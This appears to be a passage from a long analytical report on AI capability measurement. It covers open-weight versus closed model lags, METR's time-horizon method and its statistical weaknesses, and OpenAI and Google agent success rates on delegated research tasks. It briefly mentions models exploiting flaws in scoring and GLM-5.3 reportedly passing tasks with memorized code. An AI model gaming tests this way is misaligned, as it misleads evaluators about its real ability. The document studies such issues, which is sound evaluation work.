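| Source of the estimate | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
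|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Benchmarks it chose | about 2 | 2 or less (programming) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | at least 7 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | | 4 |
| CAISI | All fields | 8 | 6 |

The estimates for V4 Pro differ by six months even though the model and the date are the same, so changes over time cannot explain this. The kind of task explains a good part of it. AISI and CAISI ran different hacking tasks on GLM-5.2, and both found it similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But AISI's two kinds of hacking test gave different lags. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, that test particular skills. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human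 expert about 20 hours. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI considers the longer lag on this test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

The name of a field is a poor guide to the lag, because CAISI found a shorter lag on hacking than overall, while Epoch AI has found a longer one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee (October 2026), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

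### Public and unpublished tests

*How far behind are open models* found that open-weight models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. It attributes the difference to their developers training with public benchmarks in mind, or failing to remove all the published questions from the training data.

The public and private benchmarks also differ in other ways. All three benchmarks it classes as reasoning tests are private, so if open models are weaker at reasoning, that would look like an effect of the benchmarks being private. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private questions, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material and closed models had some exposure to ARC-AGI through the companies' own servers. Such exposure would make open models' lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

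CAISI came closer to a controlled comparison by running the same models, with the same basic agent software, on a public programming benchmark and an unpublished one. The table combines scores from its two reports.

| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% |
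| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 90% | 80% |

The open-weight models are close to Opus 4.6 on the public test and far behind it on the unpublished one, as the training explanation predicts. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost the same as they do on both. The gaps between closed models also differ between the two tests. Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public test but 17 points behind on the unpublished one. It is also 8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the public test but hardly ahead on the unpublished one. The PortBench scores have margins of error of about 3 to 5 points, too small to explain the larger differences.

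Either public scores overstate the ability of several closed models too, or rewriting a program and fixing a bug require somewhat different abilities. To find out which, someone would have to create new bug-fixing tasks by the same procedure as SWE-bench Verified, as Recht and colleagues did when they collected new photographs for ImageNet.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models memorize published code. It describes tests by the security company Irregular, which found code recalled from memory in roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined on open-source software. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the effect on the measured lag depends on whether memorization raises the scores of open or closed models more.

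The estimated lag also varies between public benchmarks. In Z.ai's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. An estimate based only on CyberGym would show no lag behind those two models.

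### Test settings

Some testing practices make open-weight models look weaker. Testers with private questions often rent the model from another hosting company to avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's servers, and software faults at the hosting company can lower the model's scores unnoticed. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own cloud servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing scores that the developers had reported. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

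CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. For its capability tests, CAISI also turned off the outer layer of safeguards on closed models, which would otherwise have blocked some of the hacking tasks. This is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but the closed models it tested were more capable at hacking than the versions most customers can use.

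No evaluator has measured how many months these settings together add to the lag. AISI checked its token limit, which caps how much text a model can process in an attempt. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models matched the open ones.

### What the evaluators stand to gain

Many of the organisations that publish estimates have an interest in how large the lag appears. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. DeepSeek and Z.ai benefit if their models appear to have caught up, as does Mozilla, which favours open models. Mozilla put the lag at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

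Anthropic could benefit from either a long or a short lag, since a long one helps it sell closed models and a short one supports its warnings about misuse. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong cyber abilities of the kind they had announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier.

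These interests are a reason to check an evaluator's choices, but they do not predict its estimates well. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lags by four months on hacking, which is the same as AISI's estimate and shorter than the lag Epoch AI later found for GLM-5.3.

### Has the lag changed?

AISI has the best evidence of a change in the lag, because it kept a fixed subset of its short tasks to compare models over time. In its tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models, and the two from 2026 were four to seven months behind. However, the newer models had only caught up with closed models from February or earlier. AISI notes that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability in April's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

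CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the second assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. Epoch AI's estimate from its general index rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Neither change is convincing on its own, because a difference of one or two points can move the lag considerably. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks.

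Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that the trend can depend on the choice of measure. The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. He noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in programming. On the predicted day, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days, though on a different index.

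The lag may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that tighter American export rules and new obstacles to training on the outputs of closed models could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. It gave Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so any difference between this gap and earlier ones would partly reflect the new tests.

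## METR's time horizon and its sample of software tasks

Most of the estimates so far combine benchmarks that others built for other purposes. METR assembles its own tasks and times skilled people on them. It then expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its plot of time horizons against release dates is now among the best-known evidence on the pace of AI progress.

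The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can handle, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

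METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs the model on each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Staff review attempts in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and change the result if necessary.

METR (2026) gives the equation that it fits to these results:

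p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the Epoch Capabilities Index, including the S-shaped curve σ, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1/4, while human time rises by the same factor, so β is 1. The model's horizon is one hour, which is halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale because it is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. The estimate does not require any one-hour tasks. If the model had passed 30% of its attempts at the four-hour tasks, β would be about 0.8 and the horizon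 about 84 minutes.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes in the first example.

Many of the tasks come in families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates confidence intervals by repeating the fit many times with random redraws of the families, tasks and attempts. As with other benchmarks, the intervals do not account for kinds of task that METR left out.

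The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. A rise from one hour to four hours in ten months, for example, is two doublings, or one every five months. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the horizon estimates do not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

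### The tasks and the people who timed them

Since January 2026, METR has used a version of its task suite that contains 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 66 are short software tasks from SWAA, and five are AI research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a human about one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

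METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Each task must also be a coherent unit of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily divide them up. These rules allow fair comparisons between people and models, but they favour the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

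The people METR times on the tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin objects that they are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four attempts per task, and that 29% of the tasks have no usable measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

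METR's data is weakest for the longest tasks. It has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it relies on estimates for the rest. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, based on tasks that have both an estimate and measured times. A single measured attempt is not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three.

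METR also says that its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hires know little about a task's background. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

If METR's times are too long by the same factor for every task, the doubling time is unaffected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several other errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since many of the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor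 of 2.3 in either direction.

If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, which could change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. If, for example, the people who did the long tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, recent models' horizons would be half as long as they should be relative to early models' horizons, and the plot would miss one doubling.

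### What a new set of tasks changed

In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description or human time of 53 others (METR, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and comparing the old and new estimates shows how much a trend can depend on the sample of tasks. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

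| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

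Each model's new estimate is within its old confidence interval, except for the second GPT-4 version, which falls just outside. But the older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up, so the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months later, the horizon doubled on average every 6.2 months on the original suite and every 4.9 months on the new one.

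Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. The old and new trends agree partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old estimates in both.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old trend's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. However, that interval describes how the trend might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, so a completely new sample could have moved the trend further.

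### When the hard tasks run out

In February, METR (2026) reported that the new suite was nearly saturated, despite the additional long tasks. That month it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, roughly twice that of GPT-5.2. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

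The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task because the model failed too few long tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%. When METR resamples the tasks at random, some samples contain very few that the model failed, and the fitted curve then falls so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

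The plot is least precise for the newest models. At one doubling every 131 days, the interval from 5 to 66 hours spans about 16 months of progress, while the interval for the first GPT-4, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, spans about nine months.

Running out of hard tasks also makes the estimate sensitive to choices that would otherwise matter little. METR tried several variations for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | Estimated 50% horizon |
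|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row looks paradoxical because giving the model better results lowers its horizon. The equation predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Because the model has so few failures on long tasks, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which means a longer horizon.

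The third row shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR has published about 15% of the suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks. One of those five involves training a small chatbot, and Opus 4.6 solved it every time, while Opus 4.5 never did. Opus 4.6 also did much better than Opus 4.5 on three of the others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If so, a few tasks that suited the model added almost five hours to its time horizon.

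The adjustment in the last row allows for errors in the longest recorded times. These times are probably overestimates, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of between 0% and 60%.

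Most of these adjustments lower the horizons of recent models and hardly change those of older ones, so ignoring them would exaggerate recent growth. Exponential growth is so fast that a reduction from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, about two thirds of a doubling, equals less than three months of progress. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

The plot also leaves out some public models. When METR last updated its list in May, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were among those without a horizon. METR says that it has limited capacity, and that it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the result. This policy is sensible and does not favour any developer, but it could leave out the strongest models because of how well they did. METR is less able to stand behind a result when the suite's tasks are too easy for the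 model.

### The 50% threshold

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI is its unreliability. Marcus adds that METR has run out of tasks only at this threshold, and that plenty of hard ones would remain if it required 80% or 95%.

This is partly right, since METR's fit puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, well within the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon has its own errors, which mostly make it too low. Occasional failures on very short tasks and noise in the human times both lower it, and fitting other reasonable curves raises it by as much as 100% for recent models.

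METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be more sensitive to the method and to broken tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of 70 minutes imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 1, the 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

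When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely between those tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and human time fully determined the chance of success. Much of the unreliability therefore comes from particular tasks that a model cannot do, which is less of a problem for users who can identify those tasks in advance.

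### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount, however long the task is. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models without assuming that difficulty follows a straight line against the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

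Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's equation did, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original estimates. The steady rise in METR's plot may therefore describe growing ability at these software tasks better than it describes the length of task that models can complete.

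The result also affects forecasts, because the relationship between human time and difficulty is roughly straight over most of the current range but may not stay straight for tasks that take people weeks. If it flattened again, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it became steeper, they could stall while models were still improving.

### Dropping tasks that every model solves or fails

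Test designers often drop questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because such questions do not help rank the test-takers. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how this can bias an analysis of METR's data. The paper examines whether a model's risk of failing rises or falls as it works through a task. Zhao proves that the shape of the horizon curve cannot establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of tasks that differ in difficulty, each with a constant risk, can produce the same shape. Other analysts had inferred a falling risk from the curve.

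If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, passing the task twice is as hard as passing one task that is twice as long. If the risk falls during the task, two passes are equivalent to passing one task more than twice as long, and if it rises, one less than twice as long. This assumes that attempts are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, but METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

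Removing tasks according to their results distorts the comparison. Suppose that, of ten equally long tasks, a model always solves four, never solves four, and solves the other two half the time. It succeeds on a single attempt 50% of the time and on two attempts in a row 45% of the time. If an analyst drops the eight tasks with consistent results, perhaps because other models get the same results on them, the model still succeeds on a single attempt 50% of the time but on two in a row only 25%, so it looks much less consistent than it is.

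In one of Zhao's examples, the true risk of failure is constant throughout a task, so passing two tasks of equal length should be as likely as passing one task twice as long. Once the tasks that all or no models solve are dropped, passing the two appears as likely as passing one about 3.2 times as long, which an analyst would misread as a falling risk. Zhao's simulations based on the design of METR's data showed a bias in the same direction, but almost none when all the tasks were kept. The bias affects the estimate of how risk changes during a task, and the horizon can stay the same, as in the example with ten tasks.

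Using all the tasks, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The data pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models in the January 2026 dataset, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The source of the human times can therefore change a conclusion even when it makes little difference to the doubling time.

### Other domains and untidier tasks

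Marcus also objects that the plot covers only software. METR agrees that its results do not apply to all intellectual work. When it compared domains in July 2025, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Growth rates determine whether such a difference persists. If horizons in another field are 100 times shorter than in software and both double every five months, that field stays about 33 months behind. If its horizons double only every ten months, after 33 months they will be about 1,000 times shorter than in software. A similar trend across several fields is therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about what models can do in any one field.

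The measure does not work in every field. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relationship between human time and models' success on tasks that involve understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time barely predicts success, a fitted curve can still cross 50%, but the crossing point is a poor measure of what the model can do.

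Even within machine learning, the estimated time horizon depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times METR's estimate. For GPT-4 it gives 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. Yet both sets of estimates imply that the horizon doubled about every five months between the two models. This agreement is less convincing because the human times for the WeirdML tasks are language models' guesses rather than measurements.

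In METR's original paper, models did worse on messier tasks. In a later METR study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The horizon therefore overstates what models can do in ordinary jobs, where people work with others and no program can score the outcome. The effect on the trend depends on whether this gap is changing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside AI companies, that it is growing.

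### METR's newer measures

METR has since tried a measure that cannot run out of hard tasks in the same way. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the experts only below that budget. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it regards as very uncertain.

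Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a gain of about 1.5%. Because the score measures the amount of improvement rather than pass or fail, better models can keep scoring higher for as long as faster training is possible. But the results come from a single task, so they represent AI research even less well than the time-horizon suite represents software work.

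The November update by Kinniment and colleagues measures time horizons again, using a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the added tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

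Strong models are more likely to fail the longer tasks, but some of the task lengths are again estimates, because timing people on weeks-long work is slow and expensive. A change in the trend after November could also come from the new tasks, as in January, unless METR runs enough of the older models on them.

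## Tasks delegated inside AI companies compared with benchmark tasks

Researchers at AI companies delegate work to AI agents throughout the day, so the companies have a supply of tasks that nobody wrote for a test. OpenAI published success rates for these agents in September and November 2026, and Google published some of its own in October. The tasks include work that benchmark builders tend to avoid, such as launching a training run on a company's own systems. But the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so this sample is not random either.

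### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers tasks from January to July, taken from researchers' sessions with coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The records cover most, but not all, of their use of agents.

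OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the records, to judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, whereas METR timed people on most of the tasks in its suite. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of how the work had turned out, and it excluded those where the classification was uncertain.

Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tasks are excluded and that agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Open-ended tasks are probably excluded more often than tasks that end in a passing test, so the sample may lean towards checkable tasks for much the same reason that benchmarks do.

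The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), has the same main title as the first but a longer series and an updated method. It estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Counting only unaided successes lowers these figures considerably. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, and the two reports defined success in the same way, agents would have succeeded at over 70% of these tasks, including those where people helped. A researcher may intervene only to add a detail missing from the original request. Models never need that kind of help on METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions.

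In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because a system can do some tasks of a given length while failing most of them, and human direction counts as help in the November figures.

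Success also varied widely with the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
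| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The rates differed less between broader categories. From August to October, they were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Task length could explain some of the spread if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter than programming tasks.

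An agent that fails half the time can still save work if its failures are easy to spot. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the combination of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Some researchers complained, however, that agents produced "AI slop" that needed close review.

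### Google's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its October model, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from end to end, although some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the division's production code, but agents completed only 11.9% of code changes without human edits in September, up from 7.5% in April.

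This share depends on both how often staff try to delegate a whole change and how often agents succeed, so it is not a success rate. If staff had tried this with 12.5% of changes in April and 20% in September, and agents had succeeded at 60% of attempts in both months, the share would have risen from 7.5% to 12% without any improvement in the agents.

Google also published success rates by task length, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these rates to calculate that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

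### Naam's comparison with benchmark projections

Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, again at 80% success. He compares both companies' figures with projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the index. The projections are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google, which implies horizons of about nine hours and six hours. Naam concludes that benchmark charts are badly misleading about current capabilities and that the gap is growing.

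METR's equation, in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, can be applied to OpenAI's published percentages as an approximate check. This check uses 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer group, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. In October the odds of success were 0.85 at 2.8 hours and 0.54 at 5.7 hours, which gives a slope β of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

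This matches Naam's figure, but partly by coincidence, because he first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment is reasonable. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would never do better than 80%, however short the task. Most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person, so impossible tasks should be rarer there.

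The next table shows how much such an adjustment could change the result, assuming that impossible requests are equally common at both lengths and that agents always fail at them.

| Published rates used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March, no adjustment | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October, no adjustment | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if 10% of requests are impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
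| October, if 20% of requests are impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Even 44 minutes is only a twelfth of the projected nine hours, which supports Naam's statement that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his overall conclusion.

His projection also goes beyond anything METR has measured. The highest 80% horizon on the chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the nine-hour figure for OpenAI requires more than one further doubling. The rule of thumb is consistent with other estimates, since a gain of 14 index points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. The gap would exist without the extrapolation, because Mythos Preview's four hours is already 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

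### Whose working time counts

The comparison also depends on how well the person doing a task knows the work. METR's times are for newcomers to a task, and Naam notes that, by earlier estimates, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know well, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's participants up to 160 minutes.

If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam correctly points out that the gaps are much larger than ten, so expertise alone cannot explain them. But expertise could explain most of each gap on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's recent rate, while the remaining factor of 3.3 is less than two doublings, or about seven months.

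It is unclear how much of the factor to apply, because OpenAI's times are estimates of how long "a human" would take. If the estimates were based on a capable newcomer, they would be close to METR's times, and the gap would be mostly real. To settle this, OpenAI could have its own researchers and METR's participants do the same sample of delegated tasks.

Errors in the estimated times also make the fitted curve shallower and so lower the 80% horizon, as they do for METR.

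### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict. This finding matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. Naam acknowledges that under exponential growth even a hundredfold overestimate is only about seven doublings, so a constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its growth rate. The original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and has since updated, gives figures more than 100 times those of the companies.

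The growth in time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the table above, the 80% horizon rises by only 30% between March and October, from 13 minutes to 16. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Both results come from the same four percentages. They differ because the odds of success improved slightly more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which makes the October curve shallower.

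The 80% result is also fragile, because it depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, more than double the March figure. If it had been 38%, the horizon would be 7 minutes, about half the March figure. Naam had OpenAI's monthly series, so he used more than these four numbers for his estimate. Still, a claim that the gap is growing would be stronger if it also held at 50% success.

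A critic writing as Mouthy Infidel cited the exponential growth of METR's horizons and the Epoch index as evidence that very powerful AI might arrive soon. Hanania responds in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that Naam's chart suggests such graphs can mislead. But Naam reports that METR and *AI 2027* both expected benchmark times to differ from working times, and that *AI 2027* said so. Forecasters who expected this can accept a large gap and still defend the trend. Witkin would give the trend less weight because he thinks METR's tasks are so unrealistic that even its 80% figures invite overinterpretation.

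### What researchers choose to hand over

OpenAI's figures describe only the research tasks that its researchers gave to agents, though Naam's term for them, "real-world data", can suggest that they describe the company's research work in general. Researchers who expect an agent to fail at a task may do it themselves, and the task then never enters the data. Suppose agents could do 30% of all the tasks in a department, but researchers delegate only the most promising third, on which agents succeed 60% of the time. The published success rate would be twice the rate for all the department's tasks.

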